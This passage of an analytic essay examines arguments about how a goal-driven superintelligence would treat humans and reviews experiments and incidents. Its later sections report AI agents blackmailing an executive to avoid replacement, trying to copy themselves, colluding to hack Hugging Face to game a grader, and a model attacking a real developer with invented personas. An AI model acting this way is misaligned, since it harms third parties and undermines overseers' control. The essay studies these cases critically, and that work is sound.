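
If suffering and joy count equally, this is 40, and the life is well worth living. If k is greater than about 2.3, the value is negative. If only suffering counts, the life scores −30, whereas never being born scores 0. In that case, people's happiness makes no difference, and the conclusion follows without the AI's discovery about the balance of our experiences.

Metzinger admits that this discovery might be false, or that we could make it false. Meditation, new drugs or changes to our brains, perhaps with the AI's help, might make our lives good on balance. Metzinger adds that wild animals would still suffer even then, so the AI's verdict also depends on whose experiences it counts.

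In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor sees merit in the idea of existence bias but objects that the setup begs the question. There is probably no uniquely correct way to teach an AI ethics, so its makers have to decide what they mean by "ethics". If the AI infers people's values from their choices, it will never find that they are biased towards existence, because it will treat their efforts to stay alive as evidence of what they want. If it instead asks what they would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it still has to choose how to resolve their inconsistencies. It can reach a conclusion that nearly everyone rejects only if its makers gave it a method that allows this.

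Gloor also thinks that if an account of people's interests considers only good and bad experiences, it leaves out their life goals and what gives their lives meaning. For example, a woman halfway through writing a novel may want to finish it even if writing the second half will make her miserable.

Metzinger's AI has no attachment to its own existence, so it is not simply a human in disguise. But the scenario may still project one human view of ethics onto a machine that we have agreed to regard as the best ethicist ever. Metzinger denies that the AI has access to objective moral facts. Without such facts, calling it an authority doesn't explain why its way of making our intuitions consistent is better than ours.

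A kind AI could have other traits that would prevent the outcome. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes aiming for a superintelligence that is "humble, cautious, and multilateral". Such an AI might reach the same conclusion as Metzinger's but refuse to act on it while nearly everyone disagreed. The post also suggests that a superintelligence could itself be our worthy descendant. Someone who accepts that may not think humanity ends when the biological species does, so whether "humans" survive also depends on a judgement about what is worth preserving.

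### Goals that evolved

In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) argues that where an AI's goal came from matters more than what the goal is. People can design an AI to maximise a utility function they have written, or an AI can evolve, in which case its implicit goal is to persist, because lineages that don't persist disappear. On Menezes's view, a designed superintelligence will eventually stop doing anything, and an evolved one is likely to threaten us.

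The argument about designed AIs uses a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. The AI loses a point for each step it takes and gains 100 points if it gets the tiles in order. In Menezes's example, it can solve the puzzle in two steps and score 98. But if it can rewrite its utility function, it can make its score infinite however the tiles are arranged, and it then has no reason to do anything else. Its designers can't prevent this for ever, because a superintelligence will by definition find ways round their safeguards that they could not foresee.

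An AI that protects its goal, however, would judge this change by its original utility function. Rewriting the function takes one step and leaves the tiles out of order, which scores −1. Solving the puzzle scores 98, so the AI would do that instead. Menezes's conclusion holds for an AI that wants the highest score under whatever utility function it has later. Even that AI might do harm if it cared how long its high score lasted, because it would then have a reason to stop us from switching it off.

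Menezes also concludes, paradoxically, that better protection for a designed AI's utility function prolongs the danger. The AI is dangerous while it is clever enough to outwit us but not yet clever enough to alter the function. Prolonging this period gives the AI more time to start an evolutionary process that produces something worse. But if the AI has no wish to alter its function, the period has no natural end.

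According to Menezes, we wrongly assume that every intelligent system shares our drive for self-preservation, when only products of evolution necessarily have it. Attributing the drive to an evolved AI is therefore not projection, because selection would have produced it. But a designed AI can have a reason to survive without that drive, as the paperclip maximiser does.

Persistence alone also doesn't make an evolved AI hostile. Dogs, for example, have persisted by being good company. If people decided which AIs got copied, the AIs that pleased them would spread, at least until some could copy themselves without permission. By Menezes's own account, evolution gave humans a mixture of promptings such as hunger, loneliness, boredom and lust. It did not give us a single overriding wish to persist. An evolved AI might have a different mixture, so the claim that its drive to persist will eventually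 override everything else needs more support.

### Chickens, cattle and ants

Arguments about how a superintelligence would treat us often start from how we treat animals. Hens are our best source of eggs, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that this has not been good for them. Factory farms keep hens in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to produce eggs, and breeders have given some chickens breasts so large that the birds cannot walk. Even farmers who are fond of their cattle decide which ones mate. If companies learn to make beef without cows, there will be far fewer cows.

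This comparison effectively illustrates what it means to be useful to someone who doesn't care about you, and it doesn't assume that the AI has a farmer's character. A company or a computer that counts only eggs will choose cheap cages. But using the comparison as evidence that an AI *will* be indifferent would be projection, because it would treat the AI as a powerful human. The hopeful prediction that an AI will preserve us as we preserve pandas has the same fault. Both predictions need a reason to think that the AI's motives resemble those of the people in the comparison.

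In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants somehow had the power to make humans serve their interests, and asks what they should have told us to do. He describes the results in seven short fictional memoirs.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears, but never develop science. When a disease strikes, they carry on with their tasks while the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants' nests so that they have more to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards.

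Restricting the humans prevents such disasters but also keeps the humans from helping much. If they may only give the ants information, they can point out food but cannot explain infection. If they may take only actions an ant would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from its colony but cannot use a fungicide. In the sixth memoir, humans may do anything except alter the ants' way of life. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, which don't know what a planet is. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would want to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster.

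Conitzer stipulates that humans serve the ants, and assumes that this kind of control is technically possible. He does not claim that real humans behave this way, and he warns readers not to let sympathy for the humans distract them, since the humans stand in for AI. He does keep the real gap in understanding between humans and ants. If a superintelligence had options that we could never grasp, the goal "do what humans want" might not determine what it should do, just as no fact about ants settles whether they would enjoy space travel.

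That gap is also the premise most open to doubt. Conitzer considers but doubts the possibility that a superintelligence would be only somewhat beyond us, so that people could follow its plans with enough time and help. One of his reasons is that humans appeared very recently, so it would be surprising if we were already close to the limit of intelligence. But people, unlike ants, can ask questions, write things down and notice when they do not understand an answer. An AI could at least tell us that it was about to do something we could not follow, and we could refuse to allow it.

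Conitzer suggests that aligning a true superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. If there are objective moral facts, we might feel more comfortable letting the AI discover and act on them. But the right thing to do could be to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with lizards, and Conitzer asks whether we would accept that.

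### The same goal with different beliefs

Even a pure paperclip maximiser might treat us differently if it thought that someone was watching.

Some AI researchers have proposed training an AI in a series of larger and larger simulations, so that when it finally reaches the real world, it suspects another test and behaves well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* that a superintelligence could tell the difference. Unlike a game world, the real world is detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist. The AI could also make a brilliant trade on the stock market and watch a billion human-level trades follow within a day, which its operators would find very hard to fake.

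A more elaborate proposal involves simulations that people have not built yet. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007, and notes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* briefly mentions it as "anthropic capture". Humans who build a friendly superintelligence could use it to simulate AIs that have just taken over a world, and to reward the ones that spare their humans. If humans might have succeeded in building one, an AI that takes over can't be sure that it isn't in such a simulation.

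Let q be the probability, by the AI's estimate, that it is in such a simulation, and r the reward for sparing us, as a share of the real world's resources. If it gains nothing real by destroying simulated people, it should spare us when

q × r > (1 − q) × f

If q is 1% and f is 4.5 parts in ten billion, r only has to exceed about 4.5 parts in a hundred million. The humans who made the offer could easily provide that much.

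Yudkowsky and Soares object that the AI would have no particular reason to think the simulators wanted it to be nice to us. It would also have to consider simulators, or distant aliens, who would be upset if it *didn't* kill us. If both possibilities were equally likely and offered the same reward, they would cancel out and the AI would take the sunlight. Defenders of the proposal can answer that they are not equally likely, since humans have an obvious motive to reward AIs that spare humans. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on humans having had a real chance of building a friendly superintelligence. Soares has also argued that anyone rich enough to run the simulations would have countless other uses for their resources.

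Trade could give the AI a more ordinary reason to spare us. Economists point out that even a country that is better at producing everything can gain from trade, and Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours for 10 hotdogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
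| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, and both countries save time. But the calculation compares trading only with not trading. If Freedonia could save three hours by taking Sylvania's land, after accounting for the war, it would do better to invade. Horses could still do useful work after people had cars, but for many owners the work was no longer worth the hay. Similarly, a superintelligence would trade with us only if we could make more of what it wanted from our sunlight and land than it could make by taking them.

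A bargain struck while the AI was still weak might not protect us for long either. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* argues that once an AI is superintelligent, we can't punish it for breaking its word, and that it is unlikely to have a human sense of honour. A good trade also doesn't always require us to be alive. Soares has suggested that an AI might kill us but keep scans of our brains, in case it later met aliens who would pay for them.

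The right-hand column of this table gives a premise that each outcome needs in addition to the stipulation.

| Stipulation | Outcome for humans | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| It wants symmetry, truth or beauty | It replaces them | It can find something that serves the goal better than people do |
| It wants paperclips but gives human survival a small weight | It spares them | The weight is greater than the cost, including any delay |
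| It cares about people but also has other preferences | It keeps them but may alter them | It does not treat their objections as decisive |
| It is perfectly benevolent | It wants humanity to end peacefully | Suffering counts for much more than joy |
| Its makers designed its goal, and it can rewrite it | It becomes inert and leaves them alone | It values a high score more than what the score was meant to measure |
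| It evolved | It displaces them | Persistence overrides its other motives, and people are in its way |
| It does what people would want if they understood everything it does | They may get a future they cannot recognise | There is a fact about what they would want |
| It wants paperclips but may be in a simulation | It spares them | Simulators are more likely to reward mercy than killing |
| It wants paperclips and can trade with people | It spares them for as long as trade pays | Taking their resources would gain it less |

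## Do real AI systems have goals of the stipulated kind?

A forecast based on a stipulated goal also depends on real AI systems having similar goals. Some writers argue from theory that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximising something, while others look at what existing systems do.

### Would a capable AI have to maximise something?

The theoretical case relies on coherence theorems, which start from rules about consistent preferences and derive the conclusion that an agent acts as if it had a utility function. The best known comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets it out for mathematicians who are new to the subject. A lottery here is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem assumes four things about an agent's preferences between lotteries:

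- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences never go round in a circle.
- Continuity: a very small change in the probabilities never abruptly reverses a preference.
- Independence: if both lotteries are mixed with a third in the same proportion, the agent's preference between them stays the same.

If all four hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

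Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

where L(ω) and M(ω) are the probabilities that the lotteries give to outcome ω. Only the scale and zero point of u are arbitrary, so an observer can work out the numbers from the agent's choices. Suppose we give the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1. If the agent doesn't mind whether it gets a new factory for certain or a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst, the factory has a utility of 0.3.

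The theorem does not explain why an AI would have such tidy preferences. Levine suggests that competition may select for them. An AI that prefers staples to paperclips, paperclips to drawing pins, and drawing pins to staples might pay a cent for each of three swaps and end up with what it started with. Over time, agents like this may lose out to more consistent ones. Developers also train most AI agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward that explicitly defines an objective.

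The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue strategies that are worse by their own lights. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness, meaning that an agent ranks one of any two options as better or both as equally good. An agent can lack complete preferences without pursuing such strategies. Imagine an AI that prefers 100 paperclips to 99 but has no preference between either of these and 100 staples. A trader could offer it 100 staples for its 100 paperclips, and then 99 paperclips for the staples. The AI can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Since it gave up 100 paperclips, it refuses the 99. Nobody can exploit it in this way, yet no single utility function describes its preferences.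 Thornley has since proposed deliberately giving AIs such gaps in their preferences, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown.

The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) that the argument from exploitation fails, because even if we expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, it does not follow that the AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. Levine gives a more cautious version of the argument, claiming only that competition *may* favour such agents. But even this depends on how often anyone tries to exploit inconsistent preferences. A person with circular preferences about ice cream flavours, for example, rarely meets a trader who can profit from them.

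Even if every capable AI did have a utility function, it might be nothing like the paperclip maximiser's. In Levine's account, an outcome can be a complete history, including everything the agent did. An AI could assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it obeys an order to stop, and 0 to all others. This AI would satisfy all four conditions and let people switch it off. The theorem restricts the form of an agent's preferences, but the paperclip argument also requires those preferences to be about the final number of some object, regardless of how the agent achieves it.

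Training doesn't determine the content of a goal either. Levine points out that an agent trained to maximise a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, a program was rewarded for getting a coin in a video game, and the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go where the coin used to be.

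Since no real machine can examine every possible future, Levine also describes a rival account from neuroscience, in which an agent acts to make its predictions come true. Its goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. For example, if an animal's distribution makes a normal body temperature almost certain, getting chilled contradicts its prediction, so it looks for somewhere warm. This account overlaps with utility maximisation, since the logarithm of such a distribution works as a utility function. But the agent also seeks information for its own sake, whereas a paperclip maximiser seeks information only when it leads to more paperclips.

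### Why assume that the goal is fixed?

In a 2022 LessWrong post, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned three assumptions that writers about AI risk often make: that a powerful AI has one final goal, that this goal is a permanent part of its structure, and that an outer layer of the machine, which the post calls a "wrapper", directs all its abilities towards the goal. People are generally intelligent without a wrapper, and their goals change as they learn and grow older, so it is unclear why an AI should have one.

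Thane Ruthenis replied in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022) that training favours whatever serves the training objective and works against everything else, which should push a system towards pursuing one thing consistently. One could also reply that a mind with conflicting motives has a reason to settle the conflict, because otherwise it will spend effort undoing its own work. If it builds a factory on Monday for one motive and demolishes it on Tuesday for another, a permanent compromise might serve both motives better.

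These replies describe pressures, which may be too weak to have the expected result. Langosco's program was under pressure to collect coins. Evolution put people under pressure for much longer, and they still have many motives. An AI's compromise between motives could also include promises, habits and concern for others, and such an AI would be consistent without resembling a paperclip maximiser.

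Real AI agents can keep working towards something for a long time. A common measure, the time horizon, is the difficulty of the hardest tasks an AI completes about half the time, with difficulty measured by how long a task would take a skilled person. Levine reports that on a set of software tasks the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster recently, reaching about sixteen hours by May 2026. Seven more doublings, which would take about four years at the long-run pace, would bring it to roughly 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work. But the time horizon measures how hard a task an AI can finish, not whether it has any goal that lasts beyond the task.

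### Alien motives and safe instruction-following

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith reconstructs their argument roughly as follows. Current methods will produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to high rewards in training. Such an AI will most want a world that humans would consider almost worthless. A superintelligence with these drives will be able to take over and create that world. So if we build a superintelligence with current methods, we will lose nearly everything we value.

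Carlsmith is not sure that the drives will be so strange. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early. Evolution could not have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes as widely as possible, because they had no concept of genes. An AI's developers can at least try to attach its motives to a concept it already has. Knowing what honesty means doesn't make an AI want to be honest, but it makes that motive easier to instill.

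Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about AI often treat an AI's bizarre behaviour in an unfamiliar situation as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat its good behaviour in another unfamiliar situation as evidence that alignment is easier. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to learn from the bad cases. But the two kinds of case may not deserve equal weight, since one disaster may matter more than a great many instances of good behaviour.

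Even if the drives really are strange, Carlsmith still thinks the argument puts too much emphasis on AIs that choose their actions for the sake of long-term outcomes. If we had to let an AI optimise the whole future, small flaws in its values could be fatal. But developers can aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions in safe ways. This depends mostly on whether the AI rejects opportunities to deceive people or escape their control, and it might reject them for reasons that no human would share.

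In the earlier choice between cooperating for 10⁹ paperclips and trying to seize control for 10¹⁵, a maximiser compares the options, so a big enough prize can lead it to try seizing control even when its chances are poor. An AI that rejects seizing control as a type of action never makes the comparison, so increasing the prize to 10³⁰ would change nothing. Such an AI could be safe even if it had a quite peculiar attitude to paperclips.

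Carlsmith compares this with image recognition programs, which can make mistakes that no person would make but are reliable enough for many uses. An AI's refusals might similarly be odd in detail but dependable in practice. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a clever AI that also cares about long-term outcomes may look for plans that its refusals don't cover. For example, an AI that will not lie could still mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. He thinks relying on strange drives to keep smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power is extremely dangerous, though less hopeless than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

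In the same essay, Carlsmith wrote that AIs had already deceived people, resisted shutdown and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. He thought they had mostly done so for reasons a human can recognise, such as being helpful, avoiding harm, playing a familiar kind of character or finishing the task. Another possible explanation was that some models had come to value power or survival for its own sake. None of the cases seemed to involve an AI that went rogue to pursue a truly alien long-term goal, though Carlsmith added that this could change fast.

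### Do we already know what future AIs will want?

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI systems do not form goals at random, and that we know "quite a lot" about what future systems' goals will be without having to stipulate them. The leading AI companies want to build artificial workers. A good worker has to promote the success of the company that employs it, and companies often succeed at one another's expense. The philosophers conclude that developers will create AIs that reliably pursue the interests of some people against the interests of others.

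This is a much better starting point for a forecast than a sole goal of making paperclips, because it reflects what developers are trying to do. It also avoids an objection to counting arguments, which is that nobody chooses an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. Cappelen and colleagues derive conflict from it, and they add the usual instrumental reasons for conflict, which are competition over scarce resources and over control.

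They also consider whether harmless indifference could last. If a company builds a brilliant AI that flies off into space without hurting anyone, the company gains nothing, so it will build another that stays and does something useful. On this view, commercial pressure selects against AIs that leave us alone. The argument seems right about AIs that do no work, but an AI can be useful to people without being dangerous to them.

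Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation-states also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and get into serious conflicts, but we would not conclude from this alone that a powerful enough state would destroy humanity. Someone who predicted that would have to describe how it would happen, perhaps by pointing to nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues give no comparable account for AI.

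Like Thorstad, Svarc thinks instrumental convergence is too weak to fill the gap, because it does not show how far an AI would go in pursuing power. Svarc suggests that as AIs become more capable, their goals may also become more varied and include deference to people or a wish to avoid violence.

Svarc admits that this suggestion is speculative, but it shows that the conclusion does not follow from AI workers having goals. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that states consist of people, who have their own reasons not to destroy humanity. An economy run by AI workers might lack this protection. The dispute then returns to what the workers want besides their employers' success, which we cannot learn from a job description.

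### Making the stipulation real

An assigned goal is one that experimenters give to a real AI model, usually in its instructions. It can be the sort of goal that a philosopher would only stipulate. The experimenters also choose the situation, but the abilities are the model's own. They watch what the model does instead of deriving how it would treat people.

The best-known study of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their collaborators. They tested sixteen models from several developers. In the main scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company and is assigned the goal of advancing American interests. It learns from the messages that the company is changing its strategy, that an executive called Kyle plans to replace the model that afternoon, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed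 him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The researchers then varied the conditions. When the company's plans agreed with the assigned goal and nobody threatened to replace the model, harmful behaviour almost disappeared. A threat of replacement led most of the models tested to blackmail, even without a conflict over goals. Telling the models not to behave in these ways reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

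One of these variations comes close to the test for separating means-end reasoning from a human reaction. The experimenters told some models that their replacement would pursue the same goal. A machine that cared only about the goal would have little reason to object, just as a paperclip maximiser should accept being replaced by a better paperclip maker. Many models blackmailed Kyle anyway, so the assigned goal does not fully explain what they did. They may have given some weight to their own survival, or acted as a threatened character would in the kind of story they had learned from. These explanations lead to different predictions about when the behaviour occurs.

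*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested models more directly for instrumental convergence. The researchers expected models trained mainly by reinforcement learning to pursue unintended intermediate goals more often than models trained on human approval. In one case, a model tasked with making money tried to copy itself. The paperclip argument predicts this behaviour, since copies can go on earning. But a model trained on many texts about AIs copying themselves might also do it by imitating those texts in a similar situation.

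A more basic difference is that the paperclip maximiser wants paperclips for their own sake and resists anyone who tries to change that goal, whereas a language model will normally drop an assigned goal as soon as its instructions contain another. If the model wants anything for its own sake, following its instructions is a better candidate than the assigned goal. These experiments are therefore a much better test of what a model will do to achieve an assigned goal than of whether it has a goal of the stipulated kind.

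*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, criticises studies that claim to find AIs "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals of their own. It compares them with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Those researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. The paper argues that the studies of scheming have the same faults.

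The criticism is strongest against striking transcripts that come without comparisons. *Agentic Misalignment* reports rates and includes control conditions, so it is more than an anecdote. The paper also acknowledges that its scenario was artificial. The scenario left the models few good options and put the compromising information right next to the threat, where a reader of fiction would expect it to matter. The 96% rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would blackmail a real employer, but the result is much better evidence that a model *can* act against people when this serves an ordinary-sounding goal.

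### How far can behaviour reveal a goal?

Better experiments would not remove the problem entirely, because there are mathematical limits to what anyone can learn about an agent by watching it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for an agent that chooses the best action according to its internal model of the world. Even when observers know the agent's goal, and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where they have watched it, the observers may be unable to tell what it will do in a new environment.

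Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It knows exactly how often each works for patients with high or low blood pressure. The developers now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. At least two internal models fit everything that the observers have seen, but lead to different choices:

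| Patients | Treatment A works | Treatment B works | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those observed so far | 40% | 60% | B |
| Those on the second drug, if the AI has one internal model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Those on the second drug, if the AI has the other internal model | 80% | 40% | A |

The internal models differ because blood pressure and recovery partly depend on hidden facts about each patient. Observing how well people with a certain blood pressure recover doesn't show what would happen if a drug gave everyone that blood pressure.

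Bellot and colleagues also derive an exact condition for when observers can rule out at least one decision in the new situation. Roughly, this is easier if the situation was already common in the data, and if it hardly ever occurred, past behaviour rules out almost nothing. This is discouraging for forecasts about superintelligence, because the opportunity that matters most, a realistic chance to take control of the world, has never come up. They also prove that observers cannot tell from behaviour alone how much harm an AI believes its decisions cause.

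The problem is worse if observers don't know the goal either. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that someone who knows an agent's goal can work out its picture of cause and effect from nearly optimal choices across many altered environments. Observers can't work out both the goal and the picture from behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations produce the same behaviour. For instance, if a delivery drone puts a pizza down on a motorway, its goal may be to cause an accident, or its map may show the motorway as the customer's address.

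These results concern only behaviour. Researchers can also question a language model, examine its internals, and read its reasoning text. All three methods can mislead, but they add evidence that the theorems leave out. They were especially important in two incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents caused trouble that nobody had planned as part of an experiment.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

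In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking problems. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR.

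Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had been given impossible problems. They still wanted a passing score, where "wanted" only summarises how they behaved, and they looked for a general way to fool the marking program. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the marking worked, not to steal the answers.

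Much of this fits the thought experiment. A passing score has nothing to do with Hugging Face, and the agents attacked the company as a means to an end. According to a version of the report published by Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought the research would be widely useful and were inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the main period, over 90% soon took part.

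Their beliefs mattered as much as their aim. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct-looking answers without solving the problems. They held these back because they believed the marking program would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. If the agents had known this, wanting a passing score would still have given them a reason to cheat, but not to attack Hugging Face.

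In other respects the agents were unlike a paperclip maximiser. A pass is a limited goal, and OpenAI could easily have awarded one to every agent. Some agents also took part in experiments that might ruin their own results, to get information for the others. A general wish to help peers explains this more naturally than concern for their own scores does, and the agents' written reasoning supports that explanation. However, an agent that cared only about its own score might do the same if it thought it had already failed, and some of these agents did think so.

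Levine remarks that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and that they got it from another AI agent, not a human. That is true of the attack itself, and it is an important difference from the experiments with assigned goals. The aim behind the attack is easier to explain, because the agents were taking a test and developers train such systems to do well on tests. The investigation did not cover exactly how training produced this attitude, so that remains unknown.

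The motives also need to be interpreted with caution because the records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. The investigators found that these readers often made mistakes or took on the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Redwood Research's version of the report warns that this could have made the studied agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was.

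### Knowing better and doing it anyway

The other incident happened in AISI's own tests. Researchers there asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and deliberately left it with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

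Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise, so it might have mistakenly believed that the maintainer wasn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation in a simulation without internet access. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to sixteen pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

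After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every trial, even with all sixteen additions. An honest mistake about the maintainer cannot explain this. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Of the seven models in this comparison, six often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. (With a simpler question, whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three.)

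This looks rather like the superintelligence that fully understands what its makers want and doesn't care, although the model's answer to a question and its behaviour during a task may come from different things it has learned. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught Mythos 5 to judge correctly when asked directly, while having less influence on what it does in the middle of a long and difficult task. If so, saying that the model "knew" is misleading as a description of its behaviour during the task, though true of its answers to direct questions.

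The model's excuses are also hard to reconcile with a pure maximiser. Mythos 5 often argued, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants all the time. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. If the errors had been random, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers think the model may have engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching the conclusion that allowed it to continue.

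A paperclip maximiser would not need an excuse, because it gives no weight to the people it harms. Bad excuses make more sense if the model gives some weight to not harming real people but more to finishing the task, or if it has learned from human writing how people justify themselves. But many attacks came with no excuse. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacks included explicit reasoning about real harm. Mythos 5 did not attack in 22 of the 25 trials with the explicit prohibition. A machine that cared only about the protected data would have obeyed only if obeying helped it get the data.

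Both incidents fit Carlsmith's observation from the year before. The agents did serious things that nobody had asked for, but they did them to pass a test, finish a task or help other agents. Their actions can be explained without a strange long-term goal. This removes some of the support for forecasts that depend on alien values. But familiar motives can still be dangerous, since the wish to pass a test was enough to lead 700 agents to attack a company.

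Evidence of this kind may become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it suspected too often that the situation was simulated. They also think that Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, may have behaved better partly because it suspected that someone was testing its alignment. A model that doubts a situation is real may therefore attack because it thinks it is in a hacking exercise with no real victims, or hold back because it thinks its character is being tested. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it knows it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 made much the same claim about its target in July, but the maintainer was a real person.
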